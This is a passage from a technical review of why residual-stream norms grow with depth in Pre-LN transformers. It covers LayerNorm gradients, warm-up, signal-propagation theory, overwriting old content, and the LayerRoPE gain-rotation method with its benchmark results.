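Another experiment tested whether training specifically regulates the largest coordinate. McClendon and colleagues doubled the weights that write to it and found that 300 more training steps removed 73 per cent of the resulting excess in the token's root mean square. They then produced the same excess by scaling up the 16 largest coordinates together, which changed the vector's direction far less, and training removed 71 per cent. The similar results suggest that training regulates the token's total length rather than any single coordinate.

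A possible reason is that a normalisation layer passes back a smaller gradient when its input vector has a larger norm. A large norm at the sink therefore reduces the gradient that accumulates there from all the later tokens. In an experiment, removing large coordinates one at a time changed the gradient almost exactly as expected from the token's root mean square, regardless of which coordinate was removed.

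These interventions used only the 51-million-parameter model, where many other coordinates are about as large as the largest one, and removing the largest changes the token's root mean square by only about 5 per cent. With longer training, a few coordinates can dominate. In Pythia-410m, the top three supplied 55 per cent of the sink token's squared norm at step 16,000 and 99 per cent at step 143,000. It is not known whether training would still affect all coordinates in the same way at that stage.

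The ratio of the largest activation to the median can also mislead. At one layer of the small model, the largest activation peaked around step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio kept rising to about 400 because the median shrank faster.

### Two phenomena under one name

Some papers use "massive activations" to mean the steady growth of the whole residual stream. Kim and colleagues describe massive activations as hidden states that grow exponentially across layers. They cite Sun, Chen and colleagues, whose plots instead show a jump, a plateau and a fall. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term for a mean and variance that increase with depth.

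In GPT-2 XL, the norms of ordinary tokens grow steadily with depth even when the measurements leave out the first position, so massive activations at that position cannot be the source of the growth. Massive activations and steady norm growth are easy to confuse because Pre-LN limits neither.

Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which gave the heads a built-in attention sink. Most of the attention went to this sink, and massive activations disappeared, but the largest activations in each layer still increased gradually with depth. The model performed as well as the standard version.

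## The view that growth follows from adding layer outputs

The simplest explanation for norm growth is that each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, and the sum gets longer unless the vectors cancel. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) make the strongest case for this view in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*. Even outputs at right angles to the stream increase the stream's norm, so the norm can stay level only if layers systematically add outputs that point partly against the stream.

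A layer's output is unlikely to shorten the stream by chance. An output with relative update r shortens it only if its cosine similarity with the stream is below −r/2. In GPT-2 XL, whose stream has 1,600 dimensions, the cosine between the stream and a random direction has a standard deviation of 0.025. At a relative update of 0.3, a random output would need a cosine below −0.15, six standard deviations below zero. At 0.05, it would shorten the stream about one time in six, but the squared norm would still rise on average.

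Each layer computes its output from the residual stream, so Figliolia and Millidge expect the output to be positively correlated with the stream. A positive correlation makes the norm grow faster than random outputs would. They argue that early in training, the outputs point in roughly the same direction as the original embedding, so the norm can grow about linearly with the number of layers.

### Growth at initialisation

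Xiong and colleagues calculated the expected growth for an untrained, simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and d × d weight matrices. The matrices that determine the attention weights start at zero, so every position attends equally to all positions. The entries of the other matrices are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The gains are 1, and the starting vectors have an expected squared norm of d.

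Multiplying a vector u by such a random matrix leaves its expected squared norm unchanged, because each of the d output coordinates has variance ‖u‖²/d. The matrix entries are also as likely to be positive as negative, so the cross term 2x·f between the stream x and the layer output f has an expected value of zero. The expected squared norms of the stream and the output therefore add.

The MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by another matrix. In a Pre-LN model:

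1. The normalised input has a squared norm of exactly d.
2. After the first matrix, each coordinate is a normal random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. ReLU removes the negative half of the distribution. By symmetry, the positive half supplies half of the expected square, so each coordinate now contributes 1/2 and the whole vector d/2.
4. The second matrix leaves this at d/2.

The attention module averages the normalised vectors of all positions and multiplies the average by a random matrix. If the vectors are identical, their average has a squared norm of d. If they cancel completely, it is 0. Attention therefore adds between 0 and d, and a whole layer adds between d/2 and 3d/2. Starting from d, the squared norm after l layers satisfies

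(1 + l/2)d ≤ E‖x_l‖² ≤ (1 + 3l/2)d

After 48 layers, the expected squared norm is between 25d and 73d, so the stream is roughly 5 to 8.5 times as long as at the start. Its length grows with the square root of depth, and most of the growth happens in the early layers.

In a Post-LN model, the same MLP output does not make the norm grow with depth. The normalisation after attention returns the stream to a squared norm of d, the MLP raises it to 3d/2, and the next normalisation returns it to d. The squared norm just before that last normalisation is therefore 3d/2 in every layer.

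### The derivative of LayerNorm and the move to Pre-LN

Stream length also affects training, because the gradient has to pass backwards through the normalisation layers. How strongly a layer passes on a small change depends on its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. Write y for the vector x after subtracting the mean of its coordinates. With a gain of 1, LayerNorm returns √d · y/‖y‖, and differentiating gives

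J = (√d/‖y‖) · (I − yyᵀ/‖y‖²) · (I − 11ᵀ/d)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a vector of ones. The right-hand bracket removes any change in the mean. The middle bracket removes any change along y itself, since LayerNorm ignores length. Neither can stretch a vector, so the largest factor by which LayerNorm can amplify a small change is √d/‖y‖, or one over the standard deviation of the coordinates. For the vector (7, 1, −1, −7), the factor is 2/10 = 0.2. For a vector ten times as long, it is 0.02.

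In a Pre-LN model, every gradient passes through the final normalisation. The residual stream entering it has a norm of order √(Ld) after L layers, so the normalisation scales the gradient by a factor of order 1/√L. In a Post-LN model, the vector entering the last normalisation has a squared norm of 3d/2 at any depth, so the factor is about √(2/3), or 0.82. Xiong and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the gradient of the last MLP matrix is at most of order d√(ln d) in Post-LN and d√(ln d / L) in Pre-LN. The gradient is smaller in Pre-LN because the stream grows with depth.

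In Post-LN, the gradient also passes through a normalisation layer on the main path at every step towards the input. According to their more approximate analysis of lower layers, this multiplies the gradient at layer l by about (2/3)^((L−l)/2), which is 0.09 twelve layers below the top. In Pre-LN, the gradient can follow the main path without passing through the normalisation layers, whose Jacobians shrink as the norm of the residual stream grows. The gradient should therefore be about the same size in all the deeper layers.

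Measurements at initialisation matched these predictions. In translation models with 6 to 14 layers in each of two stacks, the last-layer gradient norm stayed around 1.6 in Post-LN but fell in Pre-LN as the models got deeper. In a model with 6 layers per stack, gradients increased towards the output in Post-LN and were nearly level in Pre-LN.

Large gradients near the output make a high initial learning rate risky, so Post-LN models rely on warm-up, which starts training with a tiny learning rate and raises it over the first few thousand steps. On a German–English translation task, a Post-LN model scored about 34 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with warm-up and only 8.45 without it. With 500 warm-up steps, the score was 31.16 at one peak learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate. Pre-LN models reached about 34 without warm-up, and took 9 passes through the data to get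 roughly as far as Post-LN did in 15.

Xiong and colleagues found that Post-LN needed warm-up even with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no adaptive step sizes. This counts against a competing explanation, that warm-up is needed because Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, takes erratic step sizes at first. Post-LN could also train without warm-up at a small fixed learning rate, though slowly, as expected if large gradients were the problem. These results gave the field a strong reason to prefer Pre-LN, in which the residual stream grows with depth.

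*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) separates the benefit of the unnormalised path from the effect of stream length. It shows that the Jacobian of a Pre-LN sub-layer is the identity matrix plus another term, whereas the Jacobian of a Post-LN sub-layer has no separate identity term. The identity term gives the gradient a direct path through all the layers of a Pre-LN model, but it does not guarantee a minimum gradient, because the other terms can cancel part of it.

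### Three kinds of growth compared

The square-root law assumes that layer outputs are equal in size and, on average, at right angles to the stream. Changing either assumption changes both the final norm and the influence of the last output. Suppose the stream starts with norm 1 and receives 48 outputs.

If the outputs are independent and have norm 1, the expected squared norm rises by 1 with each output and ends at 49, which corresponds to a norm of 7. The last relative update is 1/√48, or 14 per cent. If all the outputs point along the stream instead, the norm itself rises by 1 with each output and ends at 49, so the last relative update is 1/48, or 2 per cent.

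Exponential growth of 4.5 per cent per step gives a final norm of 1.045⁴⁸, or about 8.3. The rate comes from GPT-2 XL, where *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports it per layer, so each step here corresponds to the combined output of attention and MLP. The relative update this requires depends on the direction of the output. If the stream grows by a fraction g, the output has relative update r, and the cosine between them is c, then

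(1 + g)² = 1 + 2rc + r²

For the norm to grow by a factor of 1.045, r must be 0.045 if the output points along the stream (c = 1), and √(1.045² − 1), or about 0.30, if the output is at right angles to it (c = 0).

| Outputs | Norm of outputs, first to last | Final norm | First relative update | Last relative update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal size | 1 to 1 | 7 | 100% | 14% |
| Aligned, equal size | 1 to 1 | 49 | 100% | 2% |
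| Aligned, 4.5% growth | 0.045 to 0.36 | 8.3 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Orthogonal, 4.5% growth | 0.30 to 2.4 | 8.3 | 30% | 30% |

A growing stream dilutes its later layers only if their outputs don't grow in proportion to it. With orthogonal outputs and exponential growth, the last output turns the stream by 17 degrees, the same as the first. With independent outputs of equal size, the last output turns it by only 8 degrees, even though the final norm is lower. The final norm alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the later layers are diluted.

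Even a slight alignment noticeably changes the relative update needed for a given growth. Growth of 4.5 per cent needs a relative update of 30 per cent at a cosine of 0, 22 per cent at 0.1, and 42 per cent at −0.1.

GPT-2 XL looks much more like the orthogonal case than the aligned one. Based on the approximate norms of its MLP outputs and its stream, the relative update is about a third to a half, far above the 4.5 per cent expected if the outputs were aligned.

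Layer outputs can only keep pace with the growing residual stream if later layers write larger vectors. Figliolia and Millidge see two obstacles to this in Pre-LN. Because the input is normalised, a layer needs larger weights to produce larger outputs, and weight decay penalises large weights. Normalisation also removes the length of each token's stream from the layer's input. A layer can therefore match its output to the average norm at that depth, but its output will be too small for tokens with unusually long streams and too large for those with short ones.

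### Signal-propagation theory after 2020

The study of how activations and gradients change in size as they pass through a network, often one with random weights, goes by the name of signal-propagation theory. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, uses it to replace the range that Xiong and colleagues gave for attention with a specific value. Let q be the squared norm divided by d. Each Pre-LN layer then adds

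½σ_M² + σ_A² · c

to q, where σ_M and σ_A measure the scale of the initial MLP and attention weights, and c is the cosine similarity between the vectors of different tokens. The factor of ½ again comes from ReLU.

In an untrained Pre-LN network, averaging across positions makes the tokens increasingly alike, and c approaches 1. With both weight scales at 1, the increase per layer therefore approaches 3/2, the upper end of the earlier range. In a standard vision transformer, which processes image patches, the initial weights are smaller, so the same formula gives about 0.28 per layer. The squared norm grows linearly in both cases.

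Alekseev also examined transformers that replace LayerNorm with a function such as tanh, which squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. Variance grows linearly in these models too. This growth law depends on the input to each sub-layer staying bounded, and normalisation is only one way to achieve that. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that in older convolutional networks, activations at initialisation can grow exponentially without normalisation, while their variance grows linearly when each block normalises its input.

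In Pre-LN, gradients grow towards the early layers according to a power law. For the standard vision transformer, Alekseev's formula implies that gradients a quarter of the way through a 128-layer network are about 1.6 times as large as at the end. With tanh-like functions, gradients grow faster than any power law, because these functions dampen the gradient less as the stream grows. In the middle and deep layers of an untrained 128-layer vision transformer, the predicted amplification was usually within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value. Alekseev limits the theory to initialisation.

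If independent outputs make the variance proportional to the depth L, multiplying every output by 1/√L can cancel the growth. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) found that this kind of scaling stabilises the norm even in very deep networks. But *MuCon* (2026) describes a method, CompleteP, that uses 1/L instead, on the grounds that stability at initialisation is not enough.

The choice of scaling factor matters more when layer outputs are correlated. In the 48-output example, scaling each output by 1/√48 reduces the final norm from 7 to 1.4 if the outputs are independent, but only from 49 to 7.9 if they are aligned. Scaling by 1/48 limits the final norm to 2 even when every output points the same way. The norm can still exceed 2 if training makes the outputs larger.

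### Limits on trained networks

Kan and colleagues analyse networks after training by treating training as a control problem in which each layer moves the stream towards a vector that gives the right prediction. They prove that without weight decay, the best solution for a Pre-LN network can involve arbitrarily large layer outputs, because nothing in the problem penalises them. With weight decay, they prove only that the average size of the final coordinates grows at most exponentially with depth. In Peri-LN, the gains limit the length of every layer's output, so the stream's size grows at most linearly with depth and its variance at most quadratically.

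These are upper limits, and actual growth can be slower. Variance in Peri-LN grows quadratically when all the layer outputs point in the same direction. Independent outputs of the same size would give linear variance growth, as Kim and colleagues assume.

*Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues, 2026) classifies designs by how a layer's output scales with its input x. The output norm is bounded by c‖x‖^q + b, with the same constants c and b for every layer, and the exponent q determines the class. (This q is unrelated to Alekseev's.) If q is below 1, the stream can grow at most polynomially with depth. At q = 1 the limit is exponential, and above 1 it is double-exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

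A linear layer without normalisation has q = 1, since doubling its input doubles its output. A pre-LN sub-layer can have q = 0, because its output doesn't depend on the norm of the residual stream. In that case, the stream's norm can grow at most linearly with depth.

The linear limit is consistent with the exponential curves in trained Pre-LN models because it depends on the layer with the largest output. GPT-2 XL has 96 sub-layers whose outputs reach a norm of about 100, so the limit is roughly 9,600, while the actual norm is a little over 200. Below the limit, the curve can have any shape if outputs increase from layer to layer.

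The classification rules out one explanation of the exponential curves. In a design with q = 1, growth can compound because a longer stream produces larger outputs. Growth can't compound this way in Pre-LN, which fits the steering experiment in which an artificially lengthened stream gained no extra length from later layers. Exponential growth in Pre-LN therefore has to come from differences between the layers, such as larger weights in deeper layers. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that some weights in its models do increase exponentially with layer number.

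Slower growth is not always better, either. Gu and colleagues stopped two forecasting models from diverging by removing growth with q above 1. But some designs with q = 1 outperformed normalised versions with q = 0 in forecasting and in extrapolating the solutions of physical equations.

### How well addition explains trained models

If every layer added an orthogonal output of the same size, the norm could grow by at most a factor of √(b/a) between layers a and b, whatever that size was. In GPT-2 XL, the measured norm grows by a factor of almost 5 between layers 5 and 41, where this limit is 2.9. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median norm grows by a factor of 13 between layers 7 and 28, where the limit is 2.

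Alignment alone can't explain the norm growth in Qwen2.5-7B. Aligned outputs of equal size would raise the norm by a factor of at most 28/7 = 4 from layer 7 to layer 28. Orthogonal outputs would reproduce the measured norms only if their typical size rose from about 15 in the first seven layers to about 119 in the other 21. Aligned outputs would have to rise from about 6 to 24. Under either assumption, the later layers' outputs are several times larger than the early ones. In GPT-2 XL, aligned outputs of equal size could account for the total growth, but the measured MLP outputs vary in size and are too large for that.

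This difference must arise during training, because the calculation predicts that all layers have outputs of similar size at initialisation. In the Pre-LN model that Kim and colleagues tracked, variance departed from the predicted linear growth during training despite weight decay, so the penalty on large weights was too weak to prevent this.

In trained models, the outputs of different layers also resemble one another. Gahtan and colleagues compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in six models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors vary in the same pattern across texts. The average similarity was between 0.60 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

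They also calculated how similar the accumulated streams at different layers should be. Their "effective depth" equals the number of layers, L, if all the streams are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. Unrelated layer outputs of equal size give a value of 2L/(L + 1), which stays below 2 at any depth because each stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers. Addition alone therefore makes the streams of a deep network similar. Fifteen of sixteen trained models had values 20 to 44 per cent below the formula's. Adjusting the formula for the actual sizes of the outputs did not remove the gap, but accounting for their similarity did.

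This similarity doesn't necessarily make the stream longer. CKA ignores rotations, so the outputs of two layers can vary in the same pattern while pointing in completely different directions. For length, only the direction matters, and here the average relative update offers a rough check. Gahtan and colleagues divided the norm of each layer's output by the norm of the stream after that layer. Equal orthogonal outputs, starting from a stream of negligible length, would give 1/√l at layer l, and equal aligned outputs would give 1/l. Averaging over the layers gives the values in the last two columns:

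| Model | Layers | Measured average | Equal orthogonal outputs | Equal aligned outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The measured values are close to the orthogonal case at every depth and more than twice the aligned one. But they come from vectors averaged over all the tokens in a passage, so a first token with a very large norm can have a large effect on them. Averaging over layers also hides whether the relative update falls steadily through a network or stays level. For example, a stream that grew by 4.5 per cent per layer through orthogonal outputs would have a ratio of 0.29 in every layer, almost the same as the average for the 40-layer OLMo-2-13B.

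## The view that growth is learned and useful

Addition alone doesn't explain why the later layers of a trained model write much larger vectors than the early ones. Researchers who measured activation norms in GPT-2 XL in 2023 suggested that larger outputs are useful because they let a layer outweigh old content that it cannot easily remove.

### Cancelling and outweighing old content

Suppose an early layer wrote a vector v to the stream, and a later layer must write −v to remove it. The later layer receives only a normalised copy of the stream, which preserves v's size relative to the stream but not its absolute size. If the layer's weights are set to remove v exactly when the stream has norm 100, and the actual norm is 110, the layer removes 100/110 of v and leaves about 9 per cent. If the actual norm is 50, it writes −2v and leaves −v, which is as large as the original.

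Outweighing v takes less precision, because no layer has to locate or measure it. If each layer lengthens the stream by 4.5 per cent with new content, v's share of the stream halves about every 16 layers. Between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, it would fall to about a fifth. Orthogonal outputs of equal size would dilute v only to 35 per cent over the same layers.

Cancelling is easier when the norm varies little between tokens at the same layer. Heimersheim (2024) reports in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that this is the case in GPT-2, except at the first token and end-of-text markers. A layer could therefore learn the usual scale. Heimersheim used this regularity to replace the standard deviation in each LayerNorm of GPT-2 small with a constant. Replacing all of them at once broke the model irreparably, but replacing them gradually while fine-tuning on about 500 million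 tokens gave a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a normal model after similar fine-tuning.

Baroni and colleagues did the same for every size of GPT-2 up to XL, where the gap was 0.025. They had to penalize differences in norm between tokens to keep the process stable, so these differences are small but not negligible.

The layers of these models receive the stream scaled only by a constant, so they could in principle cancel old content exactly. But the models don't test the overwriting argument, because the fine-tuning was short and started from weights that already produced the growth. A model trained with fixed scales from the beginning would be a better test.

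Ordinary models do some cancelling. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) finds that some attention heads in a four-layer transformer consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. Late layers also cancel massive activations, and the norm falls near the end of some GPT-Neo and Pythia models. The 2023 researchers were surprised by the falling norms and suggested that those models had learned to predict the scale. But if models can learn that, the argument shows only that cancelling is harder than outweighing.

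Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, start from the same difficulty and build erasing into the architecture. Each sub-layer's output supplies only a direction k, a vector of length 1. Two small additional modules supply a target t between 0 and 4 and a gate β between 0 and 2, and the stream x changes by

x ← x + β(t − k·x)k

Here k·x is the stream's current component along k. With β = 1, the update replaces that component with t and leaves the components perpendicular to k unchanged.

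This lowered the loss from 2.8543 to 2.8482 in a 12-layer model and from 2.6053 to 2.6039 in a 24-layer model, with one training run each. A 12-layer control without the k·x term, which could write but not erase, did worse than the ordinary model, at 2.8608. So erasing helps within this design, but the design as a whole barely improves on plain addition. The design also caps each write at a length of 8, which rules out outputs that keep growing exponentially, so models of this depth evidently don't need such outputs if they can erase.

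### Where the larger outputs come from

Normalisation prevents a longer residual stream from producing larger outputs by itself, so the 2023 researchers considered two other explanations for the growth. Later layers could have larger weights or gains, or some property of the stream could remain after normalisation and make the outputs larger.

The number of features in the stream might be such a property. The vectors ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and ½(−1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 1. An MLP might have one hidden unit that detects the alternating pattern and another that detects the difference between the third and first coordinates. With suitable weights, the units receive (200, 0) from the first vector and (100, 100) from the second. A sigmoid function, which maps numbers to the range from 0 to 1, turns these into (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). The second output is 26 per cent longer, although the inputs were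 equally long. If the stream contained more features at deeper layers, outputs could grow with depth while the weights stayed the same size.

To test the first candidate on attention, the researchers multiplied each head's value matrix by its output matrix and computed the product's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This norm gives the typical length of the head's output for a random input. In GPT-2 XL, these norms grew roughly exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the actual attention outputs.

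The absolute sizes did not match, however. When the researchers gave all 25 heads of a layer the same random vector and added the results, the sum was five times as long as a real attention output. Each head's output was about as long as the whole layer's real output, and the sum of 25 independent vectors of equal length is √25 = 5 times as long as one of them. The researchers suggested that real heads may often attend to the first token, which might contribute less, or that random vectors are a poor model of the residual stream.

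For the MLPs, they fed normalised random vectors to every layer. The inputs had the same distribution at every depth, so any growth in the outputs had to come from the layers themselves. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew by 4.5 per cent per layer, the same rate as with real inputs. This is the best evidence for the first candidate, although the growth over those 13 steps is only a factor of 1.8, and the test can't rule out that the number of features also contributes.

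The researchers did not find one cause for the growth in MLP outputs across the whole network. Random inputs produced longer outputs than real ones and activated about four times as many hidden units. The norms of the weight matrices grew much more slowly than 4.5 per cent per layer. The share of active hidden units did rise at about that rate, even with random inputs, but only from layer 5 to about layer 20. The larger outputs of later MLPs therefore come partly from how their weights are arranged.

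The direction of the layers' outputs also contributes to the growth. In GPT-2 XL, a close comparison of standard deviations showed the stream growing much faster than it would with uncorrelated outputs, but much more slowly than with perfectly aligned ones. The outputs are therefore partly aligned with the stream, although the rough norms resemble what orthogonal outputs would produce.

### Weight decay and the cost of growth

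If weight decay penalises large weights and training produces them anyway, they are presumably useful. OPT and GPT-Neo models were trained with a weight decay of 0.1 and Pythia with 0.01, yet their norms still grew over most of the depth. But training code often exempts the LayerNorm gains from weight decay, and the 2023 tests used weight matrices with the gains already multiplied in. Some of the apparent growth in the weights could therefore be growth in gains that weight decay did not penalise.

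Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, note that OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differ in whether they apply weight decay to gains. They also propose an explanation for large gains that doesn't involve overwriting or the size of the stream.

Although the next matrix can absorb the gains of a Pre-LN model, removing all of them from a model with 120 million parameters raised the final loss by 0.028, or 0.015 after the researchers retuned the learning rate. They attribute the difference to faster training. In a simplified linear model whose weights start at 0 and whose gains start at 1, training without weight decay preserves the relation

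γⱼ² − ‖wⱼ‖² = 1

where wⱼ is the column of weights that multiplies coordinate j. If the column grows to a norm of 2, the gain must rise to √5, or about 2.2. The larger gain in turn speeds up the training of the column. A large gain in a deep layer may therefore be a by-product of large weights in the matrix after it.

The gains on sub-layer outputs in Peri-LN are different because they directly set the size of what each sub-layer adds to the residual stream. In models with 500 million parameters, Wang and colleagues found that applying weight decay to input gains helped, while applying it to output gains hurt. They argue that decaying the output gains weakens each sub-layer relative to the stream. This supports the idea that output size matters, though it doesn't show that outputs should grow with depth.

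One proposed experiment would test the overwriting argument more directly by multiplying the stream by 1/1.045, or about 0.957, at every layer before adding the new output. Old content then fades at the rate seen in GPT-2 XL even if all outputs are the same size. A Pre-LN network of this kind can compute exactly what a network with 4.5 per cent growth computes, because rescaling the whole stream doesn't change what the sub-layers receive. If the outputs stayed about the same size at every depth after training, the growth in ordinary models would probably be a way to fade old content. If they still grew at the old rate, the growth would need another explanation.

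### Gains across sixteen models

Srivastava and Kanan also think growth is useful, but for a different reason. They argue that the gains encode each layer's position in the network, much as positional encodings encode a token's position in the text.

Srivastava and Kanan's clearest example is LLaMA-2 7B. The average gain before the MLP rises almost steadily from layer to layer, and so do the upper percentiles. The direction of the gain vector also changes. Srivastava and Kanan plotted the vectors in two dimensions using multi-dimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between them as well as possible. In the plot, the layers lie in order along an arc of about 143 degrees.

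The arc is easy to over-interpret. The 143 degrees describe positions on the map, since two gain vectors with only positive coordinates cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. Multi-dimensional scaling also tends to draw any smoothly changing sequence as an arc. Among the coordinates that the researchers examined, about 99 per cent of the gains followed one shared curve, and the change in direction came from the remaining 1 per cent. Some of those outliers rose in the norms before the MLP but fell in the norms before attention, and others stayed near zero throughout.

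Most of the 16 models showed a similar pattern in the gains before the MLP, including LLaMA-3 8B, Mistral 7B and the mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS 20B. Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B did not. In Phi-2, the direction of these gains changed in order across layers, but their size showed no clear trend. The gains before attention had no clear relation to depth in any Pre-LN model, and the first and last layers often departed from the pattern. In the Peri-LN models Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, both MLP gains changed with depth, the output gain more strongly.

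### How LayerRoPE works

Srivastava and Kanan based a method called LayerRoPE on this pattern. It is named after RoPE, a common positional encoding that rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. LayerRoPE similarly rotates the gains by an angle that depends on the layer.

A normal model learns a separate gain vector for every normalisation layer. LayerRoPE learns one vector γ for each of four places: the input and output of attention, and the input and output of the MLP. All layers share these vectors. For layer l, counted from 0, the method multiplies the shared vector by

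m(l) = e^α (l + 1)^β

and rotates each pair of its coordinates by the angle

θ(l, j) = e^α′ (l + 1)^β′ · 100^(−2j/d)

where j numbers the pairs. Each place has its own learned values of α, β, α′ and β′, so the whole model needs four vectors and 16 further numbers. The rotation changes the gains and does not rotate the stream itself. For example, turning the pair of gains (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41), which switches off one coordinate and amplifies the other.

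Both β and β′ start at −0.5, so before training, the multipliers for inputs and outputs in a 24-layer model fall to about a fifth of their first-layer value by the last layer. Training can then change either slope.

### Results against other designs

Srivastava and Kanan trained Llama-style models with 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, using 80 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method up to 554 million parameters and extrapolated from those results to set it at 1.3 billion. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every size. They also trained models with 6.7 billion parameters, but on only 11.7 billion tokens and with one learning rate for all methods.

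| Method | Average accuracy on eight tasks, 1.3B | Perplexity on Lambada, 1.3B | Validation loss, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 48.0% | 21.0 | 2.545 |
| Peri-LN | 51.6% | 15.7 | 2.514 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 50.9% | 16.7 | 2.464 |
| LayerRoPE | 52.6% | 14.0 | 2.377 |

LayerNorm Scaling shrinks the normalised inputs of deeper layers by a fixed factor. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and lower perplexity means better predictions. Post-LN failed to train properly at both sizes.

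The researchers estimate that LayerRoPE reaches the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-LN model with 3.4 times less compute. They fitted a curve of loss against compute for each method and read off where LayerRoPE's curve reaches that loss. The point lies between two model sizes they trained, so the estimate doesn't require extrapolation. But Pre-LN is the weakest of the other methods in the table, so the saving over Peri-LN or LayerNorm Scaling would be smaller.

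The training set-up may also favour LayerRoPE. The models trained on sequences of only 256 tokens, without the weight decay and gradient clipping (which limits the size of single updates) that Pre-LN models normally use. LayerRoPE tolerated much higher learning rates, and at 1.3 billion parameters its chosen rate was 16 times that of Pre-LN. Some of that advantage might disappear under a standard training recipe. Chance is a less likely explanation for LayerRoPE's lower loss, which averaged 0.085 below Pre-LN's across three random seeds at 134 million parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.014.

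The depth experiments used a very narrow stream of 128 coordinates and between 48 and 512 layers. With the same learning rate for every method, Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and Post-LN failed at 192 layers and above. Pre-LN stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. DeepNet, a Post-LN variant designed for very deep networks, improved at every depth, but its loss stayed well above that of LayerRoPE, which fell almost steadily up to 512 layers. LayerRoPE also had the lowest loss at every depth after the researchers tuned the learning rate for each method.

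These networks are unusually deep for their width. The most extreme has four times as many layers as coordinates, whereas the 6.7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. The results show that LayerRoPE can train at great depth, but they give little evidence of how much a wide model would gain from more layers.

### A wider stream

The residual stream grows more with LayerRoPE than with Pre-LN. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the coordinate variance after the last layer was 4 times as large with LayerRoPE as with Pre-LN and 14 times as large as with LayerNorm Scaling, so the norms were about 2 and 3.7 times as large. Adding LayerRoPE to a Peri-LN model raised the final variance 94-fold. These measurements exclude the first token, so massive activations there can't explain the difference.

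The learned input multipliers still fell with depth, but during training the output multipliers came to rise with depth, by a factor of 6 to 25 from the first layer to the last. Smaller inputs produce smaller outputs, so part of this increase only offsets the shrinking inputs, and the rest increases the norm of the residual stream.

Training reversed the initial slope, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model always benefits from a smaller stream. But this doesn't show that the larger stream causes the lower loss. LayerNorm Scaling also beat Pre-LN, with a final variance less than a third of Pre-LN's. LayerRoPE's best learning rate in these runs was also twice that of Pre-LN, and higher learning rates tend to produce larger activations.

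An experiment with Parcae, a language model that passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times, supports the more modest conclusion that a model can predict well even when the norm of its stream is very large. With LayerRoPE, the norm of the repeatedly processed vectors reached about 10⁹ during training, compared with 10³ without it, and perplexity at 770 million parameters fell from 12.49 to 12.09. Srivastava and Kanan conclude that the size of the stream matters less than whether each layer can adjust what it reads and writes.

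### A depth code or compensation

Gains could rise with depth only because the norm of the residual stream does. As the norm grows, later layers need larger outputs to change the stream's direction by the same amount, and a larger input gain is one way to produce them. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the gains encode layer position.

The comparison with RoPE is also weaker than it looks. Attention applies the same weights at every token position, so it needs a positional signal to distinguish positions. Each layer of a normal transformer already has its own weights, and neighbouring matrices can absorb all of LayerRoPE's factors, so these fixed gains add no information that the weights could not contain. Parcae reuses its layers, so a signal that identified the current pass could add information, but LayerRoPE gives each layer the same factors on every pass. Its benefit must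 therefore come from how it changes training, as Wang and colleagues argue for gains in general.

The most telling evidence for compensation comes from LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√(l + 1). Srivastava and Kanan found that the learned gains largely undid this factor. In their 24-layer model, the fixed factor falls to 0.20 at the last layer, but the product of the fixed factor and the learned gain before attention never fell below about 0.75 of its value at the first layer. The learned gain at the last layer must therefore have been at least 3.7 times the one at the first. A network that needed only a code for depth could have left the fixed factor alone, because it already differs at every layer in a regular order.

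The absence of this pattern before attention also fits compensation better than a code for depth. A code for depth should be as useful to attention as to the MLP. If the gains only served to produce larger outputs, there would be less reason for them to rise before attention, because attention outputs in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 do not grow as fast as the stream in the later layers.

Compensation does not explain why the gains change direction. In a Peri-LN model with 134 million parameters, LayerRoPE lowered the loss from 3.0720 to 3.0252. The multiplier alone lowered it to 3.0351, and the rotation alone to 3.0533. The rotation therefore has some effect by itself, but adding it to the multiplier lowered the loss by only another 0.010, less than the variation between seeds in the comparison with Pre-LN at the same size.

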